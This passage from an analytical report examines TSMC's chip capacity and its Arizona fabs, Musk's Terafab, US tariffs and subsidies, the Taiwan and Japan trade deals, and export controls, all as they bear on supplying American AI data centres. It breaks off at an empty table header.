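TSMC's staff check data centre sites, construction and racks to make sure the chips won't sit in storage. By October the company had sent teams to inspect building work and power supplies in the United States, and Wei reported that the cloud companies were well prepared, according to Zhang. In January TSMC's managers had gone further, saying that the big cloud companies had planned their electricity five or six years earlier and that TSMC's wafers were now the real bottleneck, according to Statementdog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a transcript with a summary.

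This is more reassuring about Google or Amazon than about OpenAI, whose Ohio campus depends on gas plants that nobody has financed. Still, TSMC has a strong reason to get the answer right, because it pays for a fab years before it sells chips from it.

### The cost of an empty fab

By a rough calculation, each fab TSMC plans in Arizona would need about five years at full capacity to earn back its cost, on top of two to three years of construction. This assumes that a fab costs about $22 billion, the average for TSMC's Arizona plans, and sells 25,000 wafers a month at $20,000 each, which would bring in $6 billion a year before running costs. The risk for TSMC is that a half-empty fab would need more than ten years, and by then its best customers would have moved to newer nodes.

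AI companies face a different risk, because a chip can start earning money within months of delivery and a company without enough chips may lose users to a rival. If TSMC built too many fabs, AI companies would benefit from cheaper chips, while TSMC would be left with unused fabs.

TSMC also gains less from each extra wafer than its customers do, since it receives only about 3% of the cost of a gigawatt of data centre. Its gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs) is about 66%. Wei said he was jealous of the memory makers' 86%, but that TSMC would not suddenly charge four or five times as much, because its customers couldn't survive it.

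The last boom gave TSMC a reason for caution. It spent about half of its revenue on new plants and equipment in 2021 and 2022, and then its sales fell by around 9% in 2023 as people bought fewer phones and computers. In 2026 it is spending a record dollar amount, but only about 35% of its revenue, even though it describes demand as far stronger. A shortage of equipment to buy may explain some of the difference.

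Building too little is also risky, because customers who can't get chips will look for another supplier. Wei said in October that TSMC had no intention of leaving business to others. TSMC also had about $126 billion in cash and securities at the end of September, so it could survive misjudging demand much more easily than a developer like SB Energy.

### What TSMC is building

In January 2026 TSMC planned to spend $52 billion to $56 billion on plants and equipment that year. It raised the range to $60 billion to $64 billion in July and kept it there in October. Wei attributed the increase to higher demand and more expensive tools, so part of the extra money will not produce more chips. Advanced processes take 70 to 80% of the budget, and packaging, testing and mask-making take another 10 to 20%. TSMC has not published a figure for 2027, but analysts expected about $75 billion on average,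 according to Zhang, and the bank UBS expected $90 billion.

On the July call, an analyst said he and his colleagues assumed that demand for chips at 3 nanometres and below exceeded TSMC's supply by 30 to 50%, and asked whether the gap was actually much larger. Wei would not give a number. In October, TSMC still saw no sign of slowing demand and forecast that supply would be tighter in 2027 (박, *TSMC 반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다*, 2026). At the time, it expected its 2026 sales to rise 44% (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC raises 2026 sales growth forecast to 44%, leaves capex unchanged*, 2026).

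Over the next several years TSMC plans thirteen advanced fabs and packaging plants in Taiwan and five or six more abroad. It normally stops adding capacity to a node once it reaches its target, but it is making an exception for 3 nanometres. New fabs for that node are due in:

- Tainan, Taiwan, in the first half of 2027
- Arizona, in the third quarter of 2027
- Tainan again, in the first half of 2028
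- Japan, in 2028

Until these open, extra 3-nanometre wafers have to come from existing fabs. TSMC is converting 5-nanometre equipment in Taiwan and trying to get more wafers out of every line. It is also expanding its 2-nanometre node, which went into volume production at the end of 2025, and expects that node's annual capacity to more than double in 2027. The expansion will help AI chips designed for 2 nanometres, but it will help Rubin only if phone makers move to the newer node and free some 3-nanometre capacity.

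### Arizona

TSMC's commitment to Arizona has quadrupled since 2024, when it planned three fabs for $65 billion (Wccftech, *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*). In March 2025 the company added $100 billion. The plan then covered six fabs, two packaging plants and a research centre, with construction continuing past 2030 (Phoenix Business Journal, *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*, 2026).

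The latest $100 billion, announced in July 2026, is for four more plants, for a total of twelve, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). The $100 billion that Wei announced at the December ground-breaking was the same investment, according to Reuters' *TSMC says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

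| Plant | Process | State in December 2026 | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fab 1 | N4 (4 nm) | Running | Since late 2024 |
| Fab 2 | N3 (3 nm) | Built, installing equipment | Third quarter of 2027 |
| Fab 3 | N2 (2 nm) and newer | Under construction, equipment due September 2027 | Perhaps late 2028 |
| Fab 4 | N2 and newer | Early construction | By 2030 |
| Fab 5 | A14 is on the campus roadmap | Ground broken on 4 December | No public date |
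| Two packaging plants | Advanced packaging | Early work on the first | Reportedly by 2028 |

The late-2028 date for Fab 3 is an estimate. Chen reported in *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026) that TSMC planned to start moving equipment into Fab 2 in the fourth quarter of 2026. That is a little under a year before production, and Fab 3 could follow the same pattern. The date for Fab 4 comes from Electronics360's *TSMC to build 5 more Arizona fabs* (2026), which reported a 2030 target for Fabs 3 to 6. However, TSMC gave no production date for Fab 5 when it broke ground, according to GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026).

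TSMC first promised Fab 2 in Arizona for 2026, but the timetable that NIST, a US government agency, published with the fab's federal subsidy gave 2028. In January 2026 TSMC moved the date up to the second half of 2027 because American customers had pressed it to go faster, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's Fab 2 in Arizona to begin mass production* (2026). The building was already finished, so TSMC could save time by installing equipment sooner, which it can't do for fabs it hasn't started building.

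Fab 1 is a success by most measures. The share of its chips that work is comparable to that of TSMC's fabs in Taiwan, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional 100 billion investment in Arizona*, and Chen reported that it was contributing to profits. But it also has customers outside AI, and Arizona is supplying Apple with 100 million chips in a year, according to AppleInsider's *TSMC Arizona fab is supplying 100 million chips in a year* (2026). If each chip measures about a square centimetre, as a phone processor does, Apple is taking roughly 14,000 wafers a month, probably a large part of what the fab can make. The rest can go to chips such as Nvidia's Blackwell, which uses the same generation of process.

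Packaging is the weak point in US production of AI chips. TSMC has no advanced packaging plant running in Arizona, so most AI dies made in Phoenix have to go to Taiwan to become working chips. The company began early work on its first Arizona packaging plant in April 2026. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that it is also turning a small city in Chiayi county, Taiwan, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. Until the Arizona packaging plants open, an American-made AI chip will usually depend on Taiwan almost as much as one made in Taiwan.

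Chips also cost more to make in the United States. TSMC expects its overseas fabs, including those in Japan, to lower its gross margin by nearly two percentage points in 2026. That is roughly $3.5 billion on revenue of about $176 billion. The effect should grow to three or four points as more American fabs open. With a 66% margin, TSMC can easily absorb that, especially as subsidies and the threat of tariffs encourage it to build in Arizona. In a slump, though, it would have good reason to fill its cheaper Taiwanese fabs first.

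A slump could also delay the later Arizona plants. When two analysts asked in July when the latest $100 billion would produce results, Wei said that TSMC had a plan and was moving as fast as possible, but that the schedule would depend on the market and had no firm dates. The later part of the $265 billion is therefore more of an option than a firm commitment. If TSMC put a third of its 2026 budget into Arizona every year, it would take about thirteen years to spend the full $265 billion.

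TSMC says its Arizona site will produce "tens of thousands" of wafers a month but gives no figure for each fab. If Fab 2 reaches 25,000 a month, it will make 300,000 3-nanometre wafers a year, or 15% of TSMC's output of that node at the 2026 rate. That is enough for about 5.5 gigawatts of Rubin systems a year, by Patel's high estimate of the wafers each system needs. Fab 2 will probably be full in 2028, and its share of the node will be smaller by then. If the other three new fabs are the same size, Arizona will make about a tenth of TSMC's 3-nanometre wafers.

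The American share should be higher for newer chips. In 2025, TSMC expected that about 30% of its capacity at 2 nanometres and below would eventually be in Arizona. But most of the fabs needed to reach that share have no firm dates.

### Terafab

TSMC is also looking beyond Arizona. Wei said in October that Texas was one option and that he had sent teams there, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC confirms it is considering Terafab chipmaking expansion with Elon Musk*. Terafab is a chip complex that Musk's companies Tesla and SpaceX want to build in Austin. It would make, package and test processors and memory on one site.

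Musk has talked of starting with 100,000 wafers a month, about 60% of TSMC's entire 3-nanometre output in the spring of 2026. At the Arizona price, processor fabs of that size would cost around $90 billion. His long-term goal is to make enough chips each year for a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) of computing. At Patel's rate for Rubin, that would take 55 million wafers, more than 25 times what TSMC makes at 3 nanometres in a year. The starting target is very ambitious, but the terawatt goal is hard to take seriously as a plan for this decade.

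Intel is the only other named partner in Terafab, and the chips would go only to Tesla, SpaceX and xAI, according to *Elon Musk confirms discussions with TSMC about Terafab chipmaking collaboration* (Shilov, 2026). The project has started ordering equipment from ASML and three other toolmakers, according to the Hungarian report *TSMC és Elon Musk közös félvezetőgyárat tervez* (HardverFokusz.hu, 2026). It has offered TSMC financial support, a stake in the venture and guaranteed purchases.

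Those terms are meant to ease TSMC's fear that a fab would sit empty. They resemble the plan Altman took to TSMC in 2024, but TSMC is now far shorter of capacity.

TSMC confirmed the talks on 15 October. Wei said the two sides could work together in several ways, but that TSMC must run any fab it takes part in. *Taiwan Semiconductor Wants In on SpaceX's Terafab* (Duprey, 2026) also reports this. The condition makes sense because TSMC's main asset is its knowledge of how to make chips reliably, which it would hardly want to share with a site where Intel is a partner. *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand* (Chen, 2026) reports that supply-chain sources saw the October call as TSMC openly asserting its bargaining power.

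The talks were still at an early stage in October, according to Times of Oman's *TSMC in talks with Musk over potential role in Texas Terafab* (2026). Even with a quick agreement, construction would take two to three years, so the first chips would arrive in about 2029, too late for the campuses due in 2028. After that, Terafab would help other AI companies only indirectly, by reducing what Musk's companies buy from TSMC and Nvidia. It might also slow TSMC's own expansion, because lithography machines that ASML ships to Austin would not be available for TSMC's fabs in Tainan.

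### Intel and Samsung

Besides TSMC, only Intel and Samsung are trying to make the most advanced processors for outside customers at large scale. To adopt a new process, a customer has to learn the technology, try it with test chips, design a product for it and wait for the foundry to prepare capacity. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, estimates that this takes about five years. He has an interest in discouraging customers from leaving, but they have mostly behaved as if he were right, waiting for TSMC's wafers instead of moving their main AI chips elsewhere. Nvidia, for example, designed Rubin for TSMC's process and would have to redesign it for any other.

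Intel can help sooner with packaging than with making wafers. Its EMIB-T method can join dies that TSMC has made, and Wei said he welcomes it because it lets TSMC sell more wafers. But it doesn't ease the wafer shortage. For wafers, Intel is relying on its coming 14A process, which has Tesla as its first large customer, according to HardverFokusz.hu. Intel has American fabs and the US government as a shareholder, so it appeals to companies that want chips made in the United States, but it still has no record of making other companies' best AI chips in volume.

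Samsung is the only company that makes both advanced processors and high-bandwidth memory, so it already does much of what Musk wants Terafab to do. In 2025 it won a $16.5 billion contract to make Tesla's AI6 chip at its fab in Taylor, Texas. It could use its enormous profits from memory to expand its foundry, but those profits also give it a reason to build more memory fabs instead.

Neither company is likely to supply many of the chips for campuses that open before 2029. Their chances are better with chips that designers are just starting to plan, particularly if TSMC's shortage lasts as long as Wei expects. He thinks demand will be very strong until 2029 or 2030, though he doesn't rule out a dip before then.

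### Can chip output keep up with computing?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter had doubled about every nine months since 2024. That is 2.5-fold growth a year, down from about sixfold in 2023. Capacity for running AI agents has grown even faster, an estimated 4.6-fold in the year to mid-2026, largely because newer chips run agents better. TSMC's total production capacity has historically grown by only about 5 to 9% a year, according to 박.

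AI computing capacity can grow in three ways: TSMC can make more advanced wafers, AI chips can take up a larger share of them, and designers can get more computing out of each one. TSMC's advanced capacity is growing much faster than its total capacity. On TSMC's July earnings call, an analyst cited the company's own projections of about 25% a year for its 3- and 5-nanometre nodes from 2022 to 2027, and about 70% a year for 2 nanometres from 2026 to 2028. C.C. Wei, TSMC's chief executive, said the figures were now higher.

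AI's growing share of chip production has done much to increase the supply of AI chips, but that share can't keep rising for long. Chiam and colleagues expect it to rise at 3 nanometres from about 60% to 86% in 2027, which alone would allow about 43% more AI chips. Going from 86% to 100% would allow only another 16% and leave no capacity for phones and laptops.

The table simplifies by applying those shares to all advanced wafers. It shows how much computing per wafer would have to increase to keep total growth at 2.5-fold a year.

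| Year | AI's share of advanced wafers | Increase needed if wafer output grows 25% | Increase needed if wafer output grows 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 60% to 86% | 40% | 17% |
| 2028 | 86% to 100% at most | 72% | 43% |
| Later years | No further gain | 100% | 67% |

Epoch AI's figures for two Stargate sites suggest how much chip designers can contribute. The chips at Milam County should do about 2.4 times as much computing per watt as those at Abilene, which opened on average about two and a half years earlier, a gain of around 40% a year. The gain per wafer is larger, perhaps 70% a year if Milam County uses Rubin, because a Rubin chip has the same number of large dies as a Blackwell chip but draws much more power.

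So 2.5-fold growth looks achievable in 2027. Sustaining that rate in later years would require both the 70% gain in computing per wafer and wafer growth of nearly 50% a year. If wafer output grew by only 25% a year, AI computing would double about every eleven months with the 70% gain, or every fifteen months with a 40% gain. The faster rate also depends on each chip using more electricity, so campuses would need new power supplies to match.

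## How do tariffs, subsidies and trade deals steer chipmaking to the United States?

The American government makes it cheaper to build a fab at home and threatens to make imported chips more expensive. Most of the help comes from a tax credit worth 35% of a fab's cost. The tariff on imported chips has barely affected AI data centres, because the government exempts the chips they use. The tariff has mattered more as a threat in trade talks.

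| Instrument | What it offers | What it demands | Result by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHIPS Act grants | Cash for building fabs | Milestones, and limits on expansion in China | Up to $6.6 billion for TSMC's first three Arizona fabs |
| Chip tax credit | 35% of a fab's cost | Construction must start by the end of 2026 | A large discount on the fabs now going up |
| Intel stake | $8.9 billion for Intel | About 10% of its shares | More cash, but no record yet as a leading foundry |
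| Section 232 chip duty | Exemptions, including one for data centres | 25% on a narrow range of chips | Little direct effect on the campuses |
| Taiwan agreement | Lower tariffs and a duty-free chip quota | $250 billion of investment and $250 billion of credit guarantees | Another $100 billion from TSMC, but no ratification |
| Japan's commitment | A 15% tariff on most Japanese goods | $550 billion for projects the US president picks | About $130 billion of projects chosen, $21 billion of it for chips |

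### Grants and a tax credit

The U.S. share of the world's wafer production fell from 37% in 1990 to less than 10% in 2024, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Restoring American Semiconductor Manufacturing Leadership Through an Agreement on Trade & Investment*. Congress passed the CHIPS and Science Act in August 2022 to reverse this decline. The act provided $39 billion for factory grants, of which TSMC won up to $6.6 billion, about a tenth of the $65 billion it then planned to spend in Arizona.

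The Department of Commerce pays the grants in instalments as a company meets construction and production milestones. Recipients may not substantially expand advanced chipmaking in China for ten years, and those with large awards must share part of any profits that far exceed their forecasts.

The Act's tax credit is worth much more to TSMC than the grant. The credit began at 25% of the cost of a fab and its equipment. Trump asked Congress to scrap the Act in March 2025, but four months later Congress raised the credit to 35%. If the whole cost of a $22 billion Arizona fab qualified, TSMC would get back $7.7 billion, which would cut the fab's payback period from about five years to a little over three. Any company that builds a qualifying fab can claim the credit, so officials have less room to pick favourites than they do with grants.

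The credit covers only fabs on which construction starts by 31 December 2026. Congress set that deadline in the original Act and left it unchanged when it raised the rate. TSMC broke ground on its fifth Arizona fab 27 days before the deadline, which may help explain why it did so before announcing a production date. Plants started after the deadline would qualify only if Congress extended it.

### A tenth of Intel

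By August 2025 Intel had won about $11 billion in government awards and received $2.2 billion of it. The Trump administration used the remaining $8.9 billion to buy Intel shares at $20.47 each, well below the market price. The government also got the right to buy another 5% of Intel if the company's stake in its foundry business falls below 51%. This discourages Intel from selling its fabs, which the government sees as a safeguard against depending on TSMC.

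Taxpayers got shares for money that the previous administration had planned to give away. But the government dropped most of the conditions on that money, so it has less power to insist that Intel finish its fabs. It also has a conflict of interest, because it owns part of Intel and sets the duties that Intel's foreign rivals pay. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, which limits its influence but doesn't remove the conflict. Intel warned investors that the stake could hurt its sales abroad, which brought in about three quarters of its revenue.

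The money helped Intel's finances, but Intel also needs customers willing to trust it to make their best chips. A government can't easily secure that trust with funding, though it can press American companies to try Intel.

### The chip duty and its exemptions

Section 232 of a 1962 trade law lets the president tax imports after the Department of Commerce has investigated their effect on national security (Council on Foreign Relations, *A Guide to Trump’s Section 232 Tariffs, in Maps*). In January 2026, Trump used it to impose a 25% duty on a narrow group of advanced chips. The duty covers only processors that fall under three tariff subheadings and within certain ranges of performance and memory bandwidth, according to Stan (2026), *What the US semiconductor tariff does and does not currently touch*.

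Chips for American data centres above 100 megawatts are exempt from the tariffs, as are chips for six other uses, including research, start-ups and consumer electronics. The giant campuses are all well above that minimum, so the rule favours their operators over smaller ones. In *Applying Semiconductor and Server Tariffs to Data Centers* (2026), CCIA, a lobby group whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asks the government to remove the minimum.

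Companies imported $143.2 billion of computer processing units in the first half of 2026 and paid almost none of the duty, according to Hsiao (2026) in *Exemption that shields US$143 billion of US server imports*. Without the exemption, they would have owed about $36 billion at the 25% rate.

Nobody knows how long the exemption will last. The Department of Commerce was due to report by 1 July on whether to keep it, but in late October CCIA wrote that the review was still going on. Officials were meanwhile considering duties on servers, laptops and games consoles, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration weighs expanding chip tariffs to laptops, consoles, and servers*. Commerce Secretary Lutnick said in September that companies producing in the United States would pay no duties and the rest should expect them, according to The Korea Times' *Lutnick* (2026).

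After TSMC's ground-breaking on 4 December, Trump went further and threatened companies that don't build American plants with duties of up to 300%, depending on the industry (Lee, 2026, *Samsung, SK caught in US chip tariff crossfire*). So in early December importers faced the January duty, while the wider chip duty was still a threat.

The campuses seem likely to escape another set of duties. In November the US Trade Representative proposed tariffs on 14 economies under Section 301, a law against unfair trade practices, accusing them of having too much manufacturing capacity. The proposal cites two Korean companies' combined share of the world DRAM market, more than 70%, as an example of overproduction, even though memory is in short supply. But it leaves out semiconductors and IT equipment, according to 안 (2026), in *반도체·車, '과잉생산' 지목됐지만 이번 관세선 빠져*.

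### What Taiwan promised

Taiwan negotiated terms before the United States imposed any wider tariff. Under the agreement of 15 January 2026, Taiwanese companies are to invest at least $250 billion in chips, energy and AI in the United States, and Taiwan's government is to provide at least $250 billion in credit guarantees for further investment. In return, the United States agreed to cap its general tariff on Taiwanese goods at 15% and to give lenient tariff treatment to Taiwanese chipmakers that build American fabs.

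A guarantee costs Taiwan money only if a borrower defaults, though headlines often add the two sums to make $500 billion. TSMC has plenty of cash and hardly needs a guarantee. The guarantees would be more useful to its smaller suppliers of chemicals and parts, which might struggle to borrow enough to follow it to Arizona.

The U.S. Department of Commerce described the $250 billion in Taiwanese investment as new, but Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick counted the $100 billion that TSMC had announced in March 2025 toward it. If the $100 billion that TSMC added in July 2026 also counts, all other Taiwanese companies together would need to invest only $50 billion.

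### How the quota works

During an approved construction period, a Taiwanese company building a fab in the United States could import up to 2.5 times the fab's planned capacity without paying Section 232 duties, and would pay a reduced rate on imports above that quota. Once the fab is finished, the company could import up to 1.5 times its new American output without paying the duties.

For a fab that makes 25,000 wafers a month, the sums work out like this:

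| Wafers a month | Made in the US | Duty-free imports | Total free of duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| During construction | 0 | 62,500 | 62,500 |
| After completion | 25,000 | 37,500 | 62,500 |

The total stays the same, so American customers would lose nothing when the fab opened. Without the limit on the construction period, a company could keep the larger quota by never finishing the fab.

TSMC is building four Arizona fabs that have not yet opened. If each is planned to make 25,000 wafers a month and all four have approved construction periods, TSMC's import quota would be 250,000 wafers' worth of chips a month. That is about one and a half times its total 3-nanometre output in the spring of 2026, so the quota would easily cover the AI chips for the campuses over the next few years. It would fall to 150,000 once all four fabs were running.

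An analyst has estimated that TSMC could send everything it makes in Taiwan to the United States duty-free if 40% of its capacity were in the United States. The estimate follows from the quota for finished fabs, which is 1.5 times a company's US capacity. If TSMC made 40 of every 100 wafers in the United States, its quota would be 60, enough to cover the wafers it made elsewhere.

That is a worst case because it assumes that all of TSMC's Taiwanese chips go to the United States. If half did, a 25% American share would be enough. Many chips for American customers go into phones and servers that other companies assemble in Asia or Mexico, so the number of uninstalled chips entering the country is even smaller.

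Lutnick said the American goal was to move 40% of Taiwan's chip supply chain to the United States, which Taiwan's vice premier, Cheng Li-chiun, called impossible. TSMC is far from that share. It can make roughly 17 million wafers a year across all its nodes. If its planned Arizona campus eventually had ten fabs, each making 25,000 wafers a month, they would produce three million a year, or about 15% of TSMC's total even if the company added no capacity elsewhere. Arizona's share could be higher for the newest nodes. With 30% of its 2-nanometre capacity there, TSMC could import nearly two thirds of its Taiwanese output of those chips duty-free.

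Three practical questions could change these results. The first is whether the quota counts wafers, chips or their value. If it counts wafers, TSMC can use it for its most expensive products and pay duty on the cheap ones. The second is who can use the quota, because TSMC builds the fabs but Nvidia or a server maker often imports the finished product. The third is whether dies made in Arizona, which still have to go to Taiwan for packaging, use up the quota when they return.

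In June, Cheng was still negotiating the details. She had asked the United States to settle the quota and a list of exemptions before imposing wider chip duties, and she wanted those duties delayed as long as possible, according to *鄭麗君：美232半導體關稅定案前 擬先確認台廠優惠待遇* (2026), from the Taiwanese news agency 中央社.

### Ratification and the courts

Taiwan's legislature has not ratified the agreement. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in January that Taiwanese law requires the legislature to review it. In late November Cheng still planned to submit it once the terms were final (三立新聞網, *美301報告出爐台灣獲15%稅率 鄭麗君：台美協議底定後將送國會審議*, 2026). Opposition parties control the legislature and could reject the deal, but doing so would be risky for them. Scholars warned that the United States could respond with Section 301 duties, which have no maximum rate (廖, *國會若否決台美協議恐遭美加稅 學者示警：301稅率無上限*, 2026).

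The American side of the deal has lost part of its legal basis. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind Trump's "reciprocal" tariffs did not authorise them, including the one the deal capped at 15%. Trump replaced them with a temporary 10% global tariff. When that expired in July, a 10% Section 301 duty took effect on some Taiwanese goods. Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's Section 301 tariff rate not final* (2026) reported that the final rate would depend on the inquiry into excess capacity.

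That inquiry has now produced a proposed tariff of 15%, which is the rate Taiwan agreed to in the January deal and more than it currently pays. The Trade Representative will take comments until 5 January 2027 and hold hearings from 25 January, according to 東森美洲電視's *美對台301關稅待定案！鄭麗君：有信心維持15％不疊加* (2026).

The chip quota is more legally secure because it rests on Section 232, a separate law that the Supreme Court's ruling didn't affect. Taiwan's economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, said in November that the deal had removed the uncertainty over Section 232 duties for chips and electronics, which make up more than 70% of Taiwan's exports to the United States (郭, 2026, *美公布產能過剩301調查 擬對台課稅15%不疊加MFN*). That seems premature, because the United States has promised Taiwan good treatment under a wider duty but hasn't yet decided what that duty will be.

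### Japan's $550 billion

Japan made its commitment in 2025, in return for a 15% tariff on most of its goods, including cars, instead of the 25% Trump had threatened. A committee chaired by the American commerce secretary recommends projects after consulting Japanese officials, and the president makes the final choice. Japan then has 45 business days to provide the money. It can refuse, but the United States may then raise tariffs on Japanese goods.

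Japanese state institutions are to provide most of the money as loans and loan guarantees. The two countries split the cash from a project equally until it has paid out an agreed sum, roughly what Japan put in plus interest. After that, the United States takes 90%. If a project paid out $1 billion a year, Japan would receive $500 million a year at first and $100 million a year later. These are poor terms for a lender that carries most of the risk and doesn't choose the projects, but Japan's main benefit from the deal is the lower tariff.

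The three rounds announced so far total about $130 billion. Chips account for up to $21 billion of that, but Japan is helping to finance only about $10 billion of the chip portion. That $10 billion is less than 2% of the whole commitment, and the GlobalFoundries plants it supports won't make advanced AI processors. Japan's money could therefore do much more for the campuses' power supply than for their chip supply.

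Choosing a project also doesn't guarantee its financing. The $33 billion of gas plants in Ohio, part of the first round, still had none in November. The commitment runs until January 2029, when Trump's term ends. To use all of it by then, he would have to choose almost $16 billion of projects a month from October 2026.

### Did the policies bring the fabs?

The timing of TSMC's investments suggests that tariffs, subsidies and trade deals helped. TSMC announced its first Arizona fab, with a budget of $12 billion, in May 2020, before the CHIPS Act. It raised the total to $40 billion four months after the Act passed, and to $65 billion on the day the government announced its grant. It raised the total again to $165 billion while Trump was threatening chip tariffs, and to $265 billion six months after the Taiwan agreement.

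But AI demand was growing over much of the same period, and TSMC has been adding fabs in Taiwan too. It would probably have built many of its Arizona fabs somewhere even without the policies. Since Taiwan is cheaper and has the suppliers and most of TSMC's engineers, the policies did a lot to bring the fabs to Arizona, but much less to increase the total number of chips TSMC can make.

Supporters think making chips in the United States is worth paying extra for. A company that buys the cheapest chip doesn't account for the harm to everyone else if shipments from Taiwan stop, so private buyers will spend too little on a second source. The projects also create jobs, and TSMC's latest expansion already employs 12,000 to 15,000 construction workers (Cirrone, 2026, *Trump to break ground on massive Arizona chip plant expansion*). But construction jobs are a weak reason to subsidise fabs, because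 the government could create them more cheaply in other ways.

Making chips in America would add little to the cost of an AI campus. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, said in 2025 that chips from TSMC's Arizona fab cost her company 5% to 20% more than those from Taiwan. TSMC receives about $1.1 billion per gigawatt, so an extra 20% would add $220 million, or 0.6% of the cost of a one-gigawatt campus. The most common objection to these policies, that they raise the cost of the campuses the government wants built, is therefore a weak argument against domestic chipmaking, though it is a strong one against a tariff on servers.

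A 25% duty on all the servers and networking equipment would add $6.5 billion, or 17%, to the cost of each gigawatt at Epoch AI's prices. CCIA estimates a similar increase of 15.6%. The duty would be about six times what TSMC earns from the same gigawatt, because it would tax all of this equipment to influence where TSMC makes the processors. For the eight gigawatts in Pike County, the duty would total between $52 billion and $94 billion.

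CCIA also estimates, less convincingly, that such a duty would cost the country about $180 billion a year and put 474,000 jobs at risk. The $180 billion appears to be an even yearly share of the $900 billion in planned investment that CCIA considers at risk from 2027 to 2031, which would mean CCIA counts all of that investment as lost. In June, its estimate was $90 billion a year. The estimate doubled mainly because companies had announced larger plans, and announced plans are a poor guide to what companies will build.

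The administration could reply that the exemption and the quota exist to prevent this kind of damage, and that threatening a duty can attract investment without anyone having to pay it. That has worked fairly well so far. But the threat also creates uncertainty, because a developer borrowing now for a campus due in 2028 can't know whether its servers will cost 25% more. The threat is also weaker than it seems, because nobody can make a complete Rubin chip in the United States until TSMC has both a 3-nanometre fab and advanced packaging there. Until about 2028, a duty on those chips would be a tax that buyers couldn't avoid by choosing US-made ones.

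Letting politicians choose projects is harder to defend, because the president can use Japan's money to reward companies and states he favours, and Japan has little power to object. One can argue that private investors ignored chipmaking for decades and that somebody has to choose. But the tax credit avoids most of the risk of favouritism and has probably done more for the Arizona fabs, which is a good reason to extend it before adding to the tariffs.

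Washington's export controls can also work against its efforts to bring chipmaking to the United States. SK Hynix broke ground in August on a $4 billion plant in Indiana that will package high-bandwidth memory from the second half of 2029. But its subsidiary Solidigm has dropped a plan for two New York plants that would have made flash memory for storage and cost about $45 billion. Lee reports that SK Hynix had hoped to pay for them partly with sales from its factory in Dalian, China. It wanted to expand that factory with American chipmaking equipment, but the US government had not granted the export licences.

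## Do export controls leave more chips for American campuses?

American export controls leave more chips for campuses at home, but the rules on sales to China were making little difference by December 2026. Nvidia had stopped selling China the best chips it could get a licence for, largely because Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying them. If both governments had let China's early-2026 orders through, filling them would have used enough manufacturing capacity to equip roughly one to two gigawatts of data centres. Smuggling and new campuses in the Gulf also take chips, and the Gulf campuses use the newest ones.

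### The rules in December 2026

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) decides which chips need an export licence. It scores chips by total processing performance (TPP), which is roughly the number of operations a chip does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it handles. Nvidia's H200, a Hopper chip, has a TPP of about 16,000, and its B200, a Blackwell chip, has about 36,000.

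| Buyer | Rule for advanced AI chips |
|---|---|
| Companies in China, H200 or weaker | BIS decides case by case |
| Companies in China, Blackwell or newer | BIS normally refuses |
| Chinese-owned companies in other countries | BIS normally refuses |
| Gulf states and other countries on BIS's lists | Licence needed |
| Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand | Licence needed, unless the buyer has its headquarters in the US |
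| Data centres anywhere that rent out significant computing power to Chinese companies | Licence needed |
| Most American allies | No licence needed for ordinary sales |

These rules replaced a much broader plan. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration published BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have set licensing terms for nearly the whole world. Large American cloud companies could have qualified for easier terms by keeping at least half of their AI computing power in the United States. The Trump administration said in May 2025 that it would not enforce the plan, and BIS formally removed most of it in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

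US policy on chip sales to China changed direction more than once. In August 2025 the administration allowed sales of the H20, a chip that Nvidia had weakened to meet earlier limits. A month later the Chinese government banned its companies from buying Nvidia's products, according to ITIF (2025), a technology think tank. In December Trump agreed to sales of the much stronger H200.

Since January, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) has required an exporter to certify that its sales to China won't delay any American order for its advanced chips or divert foundry capacity from chips for American users. China can receive at most half as much of a product as American customers have received. An independent laboratory must also test samples in the United States. H200s bound for China therefore go from Taiwan to the United States first, where the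 government collects the 25% chip duty, according to *Export Controls*, a commentary from the Washington think tank CSIS.

Until November 2026 a Chinese company could avoid the limits by renting chips in another country. BIS had advised in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*. The new rule requires a licence for chips going to any data centre that provides Chinese companies with more than 12 million TPP. Tom's Hardware lists Nvidia's B300 at 60,000 TPP, so the threshold equals 200 of those chips, or fewer than three racks. Data centres that already serve such customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or cut off access, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026).

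### Do chips for China use the same production lines?

Institute for Progress' *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) makes the most detailed case that exports leave American buyers with fewer chips. It treats chips in a warehouse differently from chips that Nvidia has yet to make.

Nvidia reportedly had 700,000 H200s in stock in late 2025, and few customers outside China were buying them. Sales of H100s and H200s together had fallen from 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024 to 23,000 in the last quarter of 2025. Exporting old stock would therefore have taken few chips that American campuses would otherwise have bought. The evidence isn't conclusive, because Chinese buyers were reportedly paying about $27,000 per chip while online prices in America were $30,000 to $34,000, and some American customers might have bought more at the Chinese price.

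Making new H200s, by contrast, takes wafers, packaging and memory, which were all scarce in 2026. The table compares H200s with the chips wanted for American campuses.

| Component | H200 | Blackwell B200 | Rubin | How much they share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
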